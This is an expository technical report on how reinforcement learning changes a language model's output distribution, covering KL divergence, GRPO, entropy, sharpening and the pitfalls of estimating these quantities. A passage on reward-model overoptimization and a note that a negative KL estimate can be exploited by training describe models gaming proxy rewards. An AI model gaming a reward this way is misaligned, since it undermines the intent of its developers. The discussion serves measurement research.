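# Distribution sharpening and probability-mass relocation in a language model's divergence from its base model

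## The base model, the trained policy and the distance between them

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and samples its reply from that distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution by rewarding some of the model's outputs and making those kinds of output more likely. Researchers commonly measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number that is zero when the distribution hasn't changed and grows as the trained model departs from the original, although two very different changes can have the same KL divergence.

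Suppose that a model, asked a mathematics question, gives its most common answer 20% of the time, a certain rare answer 1% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 79%. Two copies of it are then trained differently. Model A always gives the most common answer. Model B gives the rare answer half the time and otherwise gives the remaining answers in their old proportions. Both have a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the original (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural). Yet Model A repeats an answer the original already gave often, while Model B often gives one the original almost never gave. The total divergence therefore can't show which pattern reinforcement learning produces in practice, or whether either would be evidence that the trained model maximizes something.

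The base model, π0, is the model before reinforcement learning, and the trained policy, π, is the same model afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are the model's outputs. Some studies start reinforcement learning from a model that has already been fine-tuned in other ways, and π0 then refers to that model.

### From tokens to whole outputs

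A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far, and the sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole output y of T tokens is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

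The probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities even when each token is close to certain. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give about 1 in 23,000. Most calculations therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Once we have the product, we can ignore the individual tokens and treat the model as a distribution over responses to a given prompt, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* does (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025). We leave the prompt out of the notation where it does not matter.

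The divergence between two models depends on what counts as one output. The example of Models A and B counted all replies with the same final answer as one output, but a model that reasons in writing can reach the same answer through many different texts, and the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. The KL divergence between two models' full texts is never smaller than the divergence between their final answers, because grouping texts together can only hide differences. A model's full texts may therefore diverge from its base model's even if it gives the same answers at the same rates.

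### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and assigns a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The success rate ρ is the probability that one sampled output to a given prompt is correct, which is the total probability the policy places on correct outputs. The base model's success rate is ρ0. The goal of training is to raise the average ρ over a collection of problems.

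The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on human demonstrations. One reward was for accuracy. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally with the first, was for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags.

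The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced earlier for a mathematics model and which is now common. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted one observer's view that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on DeepSeek-R1 in some way. For each question GRPO samples a group of outputs from the current policy (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero), scores them, and gives output i an "advantage":

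A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An output has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's mean and a negative one if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. A clipping rule on the ratio of new to old probabilities limits the incentive to move far in one update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this ratio for each token.

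With 0/1 rewards, if 4 of 16 outputs are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only 1 of 16 is correct, it has an advantage of 3.87 and the wrong ones have −0.26. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. A rare correct answer is therefore reinforced strongly, but only if it is sampled. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains a correct output only about 15% of the time.

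Leaving aside clipping and any KL penalty, Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that GRPO weights each problem's update by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the success rate estimated from the group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight would be ρ(1 − ρ), and a problem with a 50% success rate would get about 25 times the weight of a problem at 1%. Under GRPO, it gets about 5 times the weight. In effect, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin(√ρ) instead of ρ. Both functions rise with the success rate, but GRPO's version gives relatively more weight to problems the model seldom solves.

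Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and its average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The objective included a small penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, but they replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited divergence from a recent version of the policy and did not tie the policy to its base. A KL figure in another training log may also be measured against a recent reference, so a reader has to check which model was used.

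### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The surprisal of an output y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the base model gives it, −ln π0(y), so rare outputs have high surprisal. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and any one face of a fair die has a surprisal of ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's own outputs, each scored by that same distribution:

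H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.61, and a two-headed coin has none.

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base model compares the two models' probabilities for the same output and averages the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(π || π0) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π0(y)]

A die that shows only even numbers, each equally often, is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from a fair die, because each face that still comes up has twice its old probability. For Model A, the sum has one term, ln(1/0.20) = 1.609. For Model B, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or 1.956 − 0.342 = 1.614. The rare answer's term is larger than Model B's total distance because the term for the answers that lost probability is negative.

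KL(π || π0) weights the sum by the trained policy's probabilities, so it averages over what the model produces after training. This report uses that direction throughout. The opposite direction, KL(π0 || π), averages over the base model's outputs and can give a very different figure. It is 0.64 nats for Model B and infinite for Model A, which never gives most of the base model's answers. (A real network gives every token some probability, so the figure would be large but finite.) The divergence is never negative, but it is a distance only in a loose sense because the two directions can give different values.

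To estimate KL(π || π0), a researcher samples outputs from the trained policy, computes each one's probability under both models and averages the log ratios. The calculation does not use the reward. Small changes per token can add up to a large total over a long output. For example, an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, so per-token and per-output figures can't be compared without conversion. The per-output total equals the average surprisal of the trained policy's outputs under the base model minus the trained policy's entropy, and these two terms distinguish Model A from Model B.

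### The distance as an amount of optimization

This distance matters to the question of whether trained models maximize, in the sense of picking the best available option, because researchers often read it as the amount of optimization that training has applied. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) states this reading directly and gives a simple case. Suppose someone draws from a distribution until a sample lands in a chosen set, and keeps that sample. The KL divergence of the kept sample's distribution from the original is minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so it grows as the set becomes less likely and takes more selection to hit. A set with probability one in five gives ln 5 = 1.61 nats, which is Model A's distance, and a set with probability one in a million gives 13.8.

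Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, also has an exact cost. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it to express the "degree of optimization":

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from the outputs' ranks alone. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. If there are no ties, selecting the best of n multiplies the probability of that output by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the formula. The divergence therefore depends on how strongly the program selects, not on what it selects for. Best-of-4 gives a divergence of 0.64 nats whether the score measures truth, length or rhyme, and keeping the worst of four gives the same value.

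The most careful use of the reading is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, and not programs that verify answers. One large reward model played the part of the true standard, and smaller ones trained on its judgements served as imperfect proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimized language models against the proxies and followed the true score as the divergence grew. Their starting models had already gone through fine-tuning on human demonstrations, so π0 here is a fine-tuned model. The true score first rose and later fell, and with d for the square root of the KL divergence, simple curves fitted it well:

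best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The best-of-n curve, chosen from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The divergence is therefore a useful scale of progress within one method. Later work used it this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes it as Gao and colleagues' measure of how much optimization has occurred, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term "optimization distance".

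Divergence is an unreliable measure for comparing different methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it that way. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain. They also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without improving anything, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a very large divergence can be the sign of a bug, and *OR Else* reports earlier work that found a bias in GRPO towards longer responses. Such extra length would increase divergence from the base model without making any more answers correct.

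To measure optimization towards a goal, we need to rank the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed measuring it as the negative logarithm of the probability of doing at least as well as the achieved outcome without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) extends this to an average over the outcomes an action might have. If we treat the base model as the unoptimized case and rank correct answers above wrong ones, a wrong output scores zero and a correct one scores −ln ρ0. The following table applies this measure to the example, in nats.

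| | Only the old favourite is correct | Only the rare answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Model A | 1.61 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 2.30 |

Model A and Model B are equally far from the base model in every cell of the table. Model B does worse than the base model if the favourite is correct. Model A, despite having moved 1.61 nats, has a success rate of zero if the rare answer is correct.

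Rankings ignore how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with numerical utilities but does not find a satisfactory formula. In one attempt, adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could make the measured optimization arbitrarily low. Ignoring the size of differences hardly matters with 0/1 rewards, because there are only two ranks. The ranking itself still has to come from outside the two models' probabilities.

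## Splitting the divergence into surprisal and entropy

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the sum that defines the KL divergence separates into two parts:

KL(π || π0) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π0(y)]

= −Σ π(y) ln π0(y) − [−Σ π(y) ln π(y)]

= H(π, π0) − H(π)

H(π, π0) is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal under the base model of outputs sampled from the trained policy. H(π) is the trained policy's entropy. Lambert, in slides for a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains the difference between the two as extra code length. The most efficient code for a source gives the shortest codewords to the most common outputs. A code built for the base model encodes the trained policy's outputs in messages of average length H(π, π0), whereas a code built for the trained policy would need only H(π). No code has a shorter average length than the one built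 for the source, so the difference is never negative.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that pretraining relies on the same identity. In pretraining, the first distribution is the training text, whose entropy is fixed, so any reduction in cross-entropy reduces the KL divergence by the same amount. In reinforcement learning, the first distribution is the policy itself, and training changes both the cross-entropy and the entropy.

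### Measuring both terms from the base model

The cross-entropy is high when the trained policy gives outputs that are unlikely under the base model, but it can also be positive without any relocation, so it does not measure the amount of relocation. A policy that always gives one output has zero entropy, so its whole KL divergence is cross-entropy, whichever output it gives. Model A's 1.61 nats are therefore all cross-entropy, even though Model A only repeats the base model's most likely answer. An untrained copy of the base model also has a positive cross-entropy, equal to the base model's entropy H(π0), although no probability mass has moved.

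The remedy is to measure both terms from the base model's entropy. Subtracting H(π0) from each of them leaves the difference unchanged:

KL(π || π0) = [H(π, π0) − H(π0)] + [H(π0) − H(π)]

The first bracket is the surprisal shift and the second is the entropy drop. Both are zero for an untrained copy. We can also write the shift as a sum over outputs, in which each output contributes its change in probability times its surprisal:

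surprisal shift = Σ [π(y) − π0(y)] × [−ln π0(y)]

If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from an output with a surprisal of 1 nat to one with a surprisal of 3 nats, the shift rises by 0.2 nats. A transfer between two outputs that are equally likely under the base model doesn't change the shift and affects only the entropy drop.

| Surprisal shift | Entropy drop | Change from the base model |
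|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | The policy favours outputs the base found likely, and its outputs are less varied |
| Positive | Positive | The policy favours outputs rarer than the base's usual ones, and its outputs are less varied |
| Positive | Negative | The policy favours rarer outputs, and its outputs are more varied |
| Negative | Negative | Impossible, because the KL divergence would be negative |

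The last row rules out a model becoming both more varied and more typical of its base. If the shift is negative, the entropy must fall by at least as much. If the entropy rises, the shift must be at least as large as the rise.

### An example with four answers

The full split requires the base's entropy, which we can't calculate for models A and B without knowing how their base divides the remaining 79% among the other answers. This example therefore uses a base model that gives four answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their surprisals are 0.693, 1.204, 1.897 and 2.996 nats, and the base's entropy is their probability-weighted average, 1.142 nats.

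A policy that always answers A has a cross-entropy of 0.693 and an entropy of zero. Its surprisal shift is 0.693 − 1.142 = −0.449, its entropy drop is the full 1.142, and the KL divergence is their sum, 0.693. A second policy raises the probability of D from 0.05 to about 0.452 and scales the other three probabilities down in proportion. Its cross-entropy is 1.926 and its entropy is 1.233, so the shift is +0.784 and the drop is −0.091, which again sum to 0.693. The table adds three more policies.

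| Policy | A | B | C | D | Shift | Drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.449 | 1.142 | 0.693 |
| D raised | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.784 | −0.091 | 0.693 |
| A and D swapped | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.036 | 0 | 1.036 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.062 | 1.142 | 1.204 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.854 | 1.142 | 2.996 |

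The swapped policy has the same entropy as the base, so a researcher who tracked only entropy would see no change, even though an answer the base gave 5% of the time is now the most common. The policy that always answers B has a positive shift, even though the base gave B 30% of the time. The shift is positive because 0.30 is just below e^(−1.142), or 0.319, the probability whose surprisal equals the base's entropy. A positive shift therefore shows only that the trained policy's outputs have higher average surprisal under the base than the base's own outputs do. To tell whether the base rarely gave those outputs, a researcher must also consider the size of the shift and which outputs produced it.

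The same dividing line determines which way entropy moves when training starts to favour an output. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived the rule for a single token. A network computes a score, or logit, for each token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. If an update raises the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount ε, the entropy H of the distribution changes by

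ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + ln p)

The entropy falls if p is above e^(−H) and rises if p is below it. If we treat the four answers as tokens, a small push towards A lowers the entropy by 0.22 nats per unit of ε, and a small push towards D raises it by 0.09. Penalizing an answer has the opposite effect. *GRPODropout* (2026) derives a corresponding rule for whole outputs, which holds for one idealized kind of update but not for every parameter change a training algorithm might make.

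The rule describes small steps from the current policy, and a long run of training can reverse the direction in which entropy changes. As D's probability grows from 5%, with the others shrinking in proportion, entropy rises until D reaches about 27%, then falls, dropping below the base model's entropy once D passes about 54%. The surprisal shift grows steadily throughout. The change therefore starts in the third row of the table of signs and ends in the second, so a fall in entropy late in training is not evidence that the policy has stayed with the outputs most probable under the base model.

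### Estimating the parts from samples

These sums run over every possible text, so nobody can compute them exactly for a real language model (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The outputs sampled from the trained policy to estimate the KL divergence can also be used to estimate its two terms. The average of −ln π0(y) over these samples estimates the cross-entropy, and the average of −ln π(y) estimates the policy's entropy. Splitting the divergence into shift and drop also requires an estimate of H(π0), which comes from a second batch sampled from the base model and scored by it.

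The average is right in expectation but can be far off in a small batch. For the policy that raised D, the answer D has a log ratio of +2.20 and any other answer has −0.55. A single sample therefore gives a negative estimate 55% of the time, although the true divergence is 0.693. With 100 samples the standard error is still 0.14. The policy that always answers A has the same divergence, but its estimate has no sampling error because every sample has a log ratio of exactly 0.693.

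A common way to avoid negative estimates is to add π0(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero over the policy's outputs, as long as the policy gives every output some probability, and it makes each sample's contribution non-negative. Amini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They started from a version fine-tuned on film reviews, their base model, and trained it to write positive reviews using a preference-learning method instead of RLVR. With 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts, the plain average gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. The non-negative version gave 6.28, and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimates was 2.54, against 0.16 for the plain average. The difference came from a few negative reviews that were likely under the base model but that the trained policy almost never wrote, which makes π0(y)/π(y) very large.

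Their own estimator calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text. It uses both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of only those for the sampled token. This can't give a negative total, and it cut the standard deviation to 0.11.

More samples don't help if the sampling program draws from the wrong distribution. Developers often run language models with settings that favour likely tokens, such as a low temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier, or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a fraction p of the probability. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the sampler differs from the policy with these settings.

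Suppose a researcher samples the four-answer model with top-p set to 0.8, without having trained it. The samples now include only A (62.5% of the time) and B (37.5%), and their average surprisal is 0.885 nats instead of 1.142. Compared with the base's true entropy, this gives a surprisal shift of −0.257 and an entropy drop of +0.257, so the unchanged model appears to have become less varied and more typical. A temperature of 0.5 would produce nearly the same error, with a shift of −0.233. The KL estimate doesn't reveal the problem, because the two errors cancel and it stays at zero.

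The KL estimate itself can also be wrong. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide to the company's reinforcement learning software, warns that restricted sampling can make the measured divergence negative. For example, suppose the base model gives answer A 50% of the time and the trained policy gives it 40% of the time, still more often than any other answer. If the program always picks the top answer, every sample is A, with a log ratio of ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, and taking more samples doesn't change the estimate. Forcing a minimum length has a similar effect, since the program keeps generating text where the model would have stopped. When the training objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, a negative estimate becomes a bonus, and training may increase that bonus instead of the reward. Hugging Face recommends turning these settings off and sampling from the model's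 full distribution.

The other common mistake is scoring one policy on another's outputs. The base model's outputs have an average surprisal of 1.142 under the base regardless of the trained policy, so scoring them always gives a surprisal shift of zero. The average log ratio also changes its meaning. On the base's outputs, it is minus the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π0 || π), which comes to −0.412 for the policy that raised D. Averaging the log ratio over human-written solutions or a third model's texts gives neither direction of the divergence. The PyTorch documentation includes this warning for one of its KL estimators.

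Amini and colleagues give a correction for samples from a different policy, which is useful because training programs often reuse outputs from a slightly older version of the model. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. This works well when the two policies are close, but when they are far apart, the estimate depends on a few outputs with very large weights. If we try to measure the policy that raised D with 20 samples from the base, there is a 36% chance that D never appears, and the weighted estimate is then −0.32. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes estimating the divergence from another policy's samples as challenging in general. The correction is least reliable for relocation, because the outputs that matter most are those the base seldom produces.

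### From whole outputs to tokens

The surprisal of an output is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and the averages add up in the same way. If y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, then

KL(π || π0) = average over outputs of π of Σ_t KL(π(· | y_<t) || π0(· | y_<t))

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. To estimate the divergence between whole outputs, we let the trained policy write a text, measure the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, add up these divergences, and average over many texts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use this method. Cross-entropy and entropy have chain rules of the same form. For example, a whole output's entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along texts the model itself writes.

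That last condition makes the split into shift and drop harder to compute from tokens than the divergence, because H(π) involves prefixes written by the trained policy and H(π0) involves prefixes written by the base. To see how much this can matter, suppose a model writes two tokens, and the first chooses between two methods of solving a problem. The base chooses method 1 with probability 0.9, after which the second token is certain. It chooses method 2 with probability 0.1, after which eight second tokens are equally likely. Training makes the model always choose method 2 and changes nothing else.

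The KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, all of it from the first token. The entropy of whole outputs rises from 0.533 to 2.079, because the trained policy now always reaches the point with eight options. The entropy drop is therefore −1.546 and the surprisal shift is +3.849. Comparing the two models' token entropies along the trained policy's texts instead gives a drop of +0.325 and a shift of +1.978. This drop comes entirely from the first token, where an uncertain choice has become fixed. Both pairs add up to 2.303, but the negative drop means that outputs became more varied, while the positive one suggests that they became less varied. The token comparison measures how much more certain the model is at each point it reaches. To measure how much the variety of its complete outputs has changed, a researcher has to sample the base model separately.

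### Length and averages per token

The shift and the drop are also very sensitive to length because they are sums over tokens. Suppose that at every step the base model ends its text with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise draws a token from a distribution with an entropy of 0.3 nats. Its texts average 1,000 tokens. Training halves the probability of stopping and changes nothing else, so the average rises to 2,000. The cross-entropy and the trained policy's entropy both nearly double. The surprisal shift is about +301.0 nats and the entropy drop is about −300.7 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.3 nats.

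The very large increases in surprisal and entropy here come from longer outputs, although their signs suggest a move towards rarer and more varied ones. About 14% of the base's texts were already longer than 2,000 tokens, and the trained policy writes texts of that length in the same way. Halving the average length would reverse both signs and look like a strong preference for the base's likely outputs. Since GRPO can favour longer responses, a raw surprisal shift between a base model and its RLVR-trained version may largely measure how much longer the answers have become.

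One way to correct for length is to divide a text's total surprisal by its number of tokens. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines as the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were on average as surprising as fair coin flips. In the length example, the base model's own texts and the trained policy's texts both have a perplexity of about 1.36 under the base, so the effect of length almost disappears.

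Dividing by length can make a relocation hard to detect. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that most tokens in a 3,000-token derivation are predictable, and a small fraction determine the direction of the argument. Suppose such a derivation has an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token, and one token with a probability of 0.5 under the base model is replaced by one with a probability of 0.001. If the surprisal of the later tokens stays the same, the new text is 500 times less likely, but the average surprisal rises by only 0.002 nats per token and the perplexity goes from 1.350 to 1.353. Probability mass could therefore relocate to an entirely different method of proof with little change in either measure.

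Looking for the tokens with the highest entropy is a partial remedy. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, not how close the decision is. A position where one token has 80% of the probability and 10,000 others share the rest has an entropy of 2.34 nats, over three times that of an even choice between two tokens, though the decision is much less close. The paper proposes using the gap between the two highest probabilities instead, which is nearly 0.8 for the first position and zero for the second.

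Researchers commonly use average token entropy to track concentration during RLVR, but it can move differently from the entropy of the tokens that matter. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model trained to reason about images, found that average token entropy fell steadily between steps 140 and 220 of reinforcement learning, while tokens with an entropy above 6.8 nats became more frequent, though they remained rare. The report suggests that this increase may reflect more exploration or harder problems, but it doesn't establish either explanation. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) adds that an overall figure can't show whether the uncertainty lies in the outputs that the verifier accepts or in those it rejects, and it calculates entropy separately for each group.

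Average token entropy and the entropy of whole outputs can also move in opposite directions. If a model's outputs go from 1,000 tokens at 0.3 nats each to 2,000 tokens at 0.2 nats each, average token entropy falls by a third while the entropy of whole outputs rises from 300 nats to 400. The entropy drop in the KL split would be −100 nats, even though the falling token average in a training log would make the model look more certain. Mao and colleagues, whose measurements average over tokens, explicitly distinguish that average from the entropy of whole outputs, and both from the entropy of the final answers.

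Working with final answers removes the effects of length and wording, but a network can directly compute only the probability of a given text, not of an answer that many texts share. Researchers therefore usually estimate an answer's probability by sampling many texts and counting how often the answer appears. If the base model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a batch of 1,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

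## Sharpening as a change of temperature

A trained policy can become less varied and more typical of its base model without simply exaggerating the base's preferences. To measure how much of the divergence is exaggeration, we need a precise version of that change for comparison. The usual choice raises every output's probability to the same power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

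π_α(y) = π0(y)^α / Z_α, where Z_α = Σ π0(y)^α

These distributions form the power family of the base model. Setting α to 1 gives the base model. If one output is 10 times as likely as another under the base model, an α of 2 makes it 100 times as likely, but the ranking of outputs by probability never changes. Physicists call the operation tempering, with 1/α as the temperature. Sharpening in the strict sense is tempering with α above 1.

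For the base model with four answers, the power family looks like this, with the last three columns in nats:

| α | A | B | C | D | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.142 | 1.142 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.909 | 0.810 | 0.099 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.114 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.760 | 0.397 | 0.363 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

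Cross-entropy and entropy both fall as α rises, and entropy falls faster. This holds for any base model whose outputs aren't all equally likely. Let V be the variance of the surprisal among the outputs of π_α. Then, for each unit of α,

cross-entropy changes by −V

entropy changes by −αV

KL divergence changes by (α − 1)V

The first line restates a result from *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026). For the second, the definition of π_α gives H(π_α) = α H(π_α, π0) + ln Z_α. When we differentiate this with respect to α, the derivative of ln Z_α cancels the H(π_α, π0) term from the product rule, leaving α times the derivative of the cross-entropy. The third line is the first minus the second.

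At α = 1, the cross-entropy and the entropy fall at the same rate as α increases, so a little sharpening adds almost no KL divergence. In the example, raising α from 1 to 1.1 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.034 nats and gives a KL divergence of 0.002 nats.

### Why lowering the token temperature is different

Sampling programs have a temperature setting, which raises each next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales at every step. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), people commonly assume that this samples from the power distribution over whole texts. The paper disproves this assumption with two-token texts in which each token is either a or b. The probabilities of the four possible texts, including zero for aa, add up to 0.90. Dividing them by 0.9 gives a proper distribution without changing the comparison.

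| Text | Base | Token temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44.4% | 39.0% | 56.1% |
| ba | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| bb | 27.8% | 30.5% | 21.9% |

The first token is a 44% of the time and b 56% of the time. Lowering the temperature squares these two probabilities, so b gains. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text before adding up the texts that begin with each token, so b loses because its 56% is divided between two texts. The lower temperature therefore makes the base model's most likely text, which begins with a, less likely. It also raises the entropy of whole texts slightly, from 1.072 to 1.092 nats.

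Tomihari and Sato derive the exact size of the discrepancy for any two candidate tokens. It depends on how varied the continuations of each token are, measured by the Rényi entropy of order α:

H_α(q) = ln(Σ q^α) / (1 − α)

H_α is ln n when n continuations are equally likely. The power distribution's odds of a over b equal the low-temperature odds multiplied by exp[(α − 1)(H_α(after b) − H_α(after a))]. In the example, a has one continuation and b has two equally likely ones, so the factor is 2, and the odds rise from 0.64 under the lower temperature to 1.28 under the power distribution. Computing this correction requires the probabilities of all possible continuations, so adjusting one token at a time can't reproduce it. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) state in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

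Lowering the token temperature and sharpening over whole texts can produce texts of very different lengths. Suppose a model ends its text with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step and otherwise chooses evenly between two tokens, so that its texts average about 1,000 tokens. With a token temperature of 0.5, the chance of stopping falls to about 1 in 500,000, and the average length rises to about 500,000 tokens. With α = 2 over whole texts, which squares each text's probability before renormalizing, the average falls to about one token. This is because each extra token doubles the number of possible texts but divides the squared probability of each by slightly more than four, so their total weight roughly halves. Real models rarely stop in the middle of an argument, which limits the effect, but the preference for short texts still causes problems in the experiments below.

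### Sharpening and remainder

The power family lets us split a trained policy's divergence in a second way. Choose α* so that π_α* has the same cross-entropy under the base as the trained policy π. This sharpened copy of the base gives outputs that are as typical of the base, on average, as the policy's outputs are. Expanding the definition of KL divergence for any α gives

KL(π || π_α) = α H(π, π0) + ln Z_α − H(π)

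At α*, we can replace H(π, π0) with H(π_α*, π0), and the first two terms become H(π_α*). So

KL(π || π_α*) = H(π_α*) − H(π)

KL(π_α* || π0) = H(π, π0) − H(π_α*)

Adding these cancels H(π_α*) and leaves the whole divergence:

KL(π || π0) = KL(π || π_α*) + KL(π_α* || π0)

Information theorists call this a Pythagorean relation because the divergences add up as the squares of the sides of a right-angled triangle do. Both terms are at least zero. The second term is the sharpening part, the smallest possible divergence from the base for any policy with this cross-entropy. The first term is the remainder, and it equals the amount by which the policy's entropy is lower than the sharpened copy's.

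The following table splits the divergence of several policies for the four-answer base.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | α* | Sharpening | Remainder | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A and B only | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.223 |
| Mostly A, some D | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.34 | 0.017 | 0.599 | 0.616 |
| D raised | 0.2885 | 0.1731 | 0.0866 | 0.4518 | below 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

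The third policy has a surprisal shift of −0.104 and an entropy drop of 0.719, so by those measures it has become more typical of the base and less varied. But it has also tripled the probability of the rarest answer and cut the probabilities of the two in the middle, which raising the base probabilities to a single power could not do. Under the new split, sharpening accounts for less than 3% of its divergence from the base.

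However, a large remainder doesn't prove relocation. The second policy keeps the two most likely answers in their old proportions and drops the others. No rare answer gains probability, but 44% of the divergence is remainder, because sharpening with a power never removes an answer completely and always changes the ratio between two answers with unequal probabilities.

If a policy's outputs have higher average surprisal under the base than the base's own outputs, its α* is below 1, which flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. In the last row, the policy that raised D has an α* of about −0.3, and this negative power reverses the base's ranking of the answers. The formula would still assign 0.57 of the 0.69 nats to KL(π_α* || π0), but that part should not be called sharpening.

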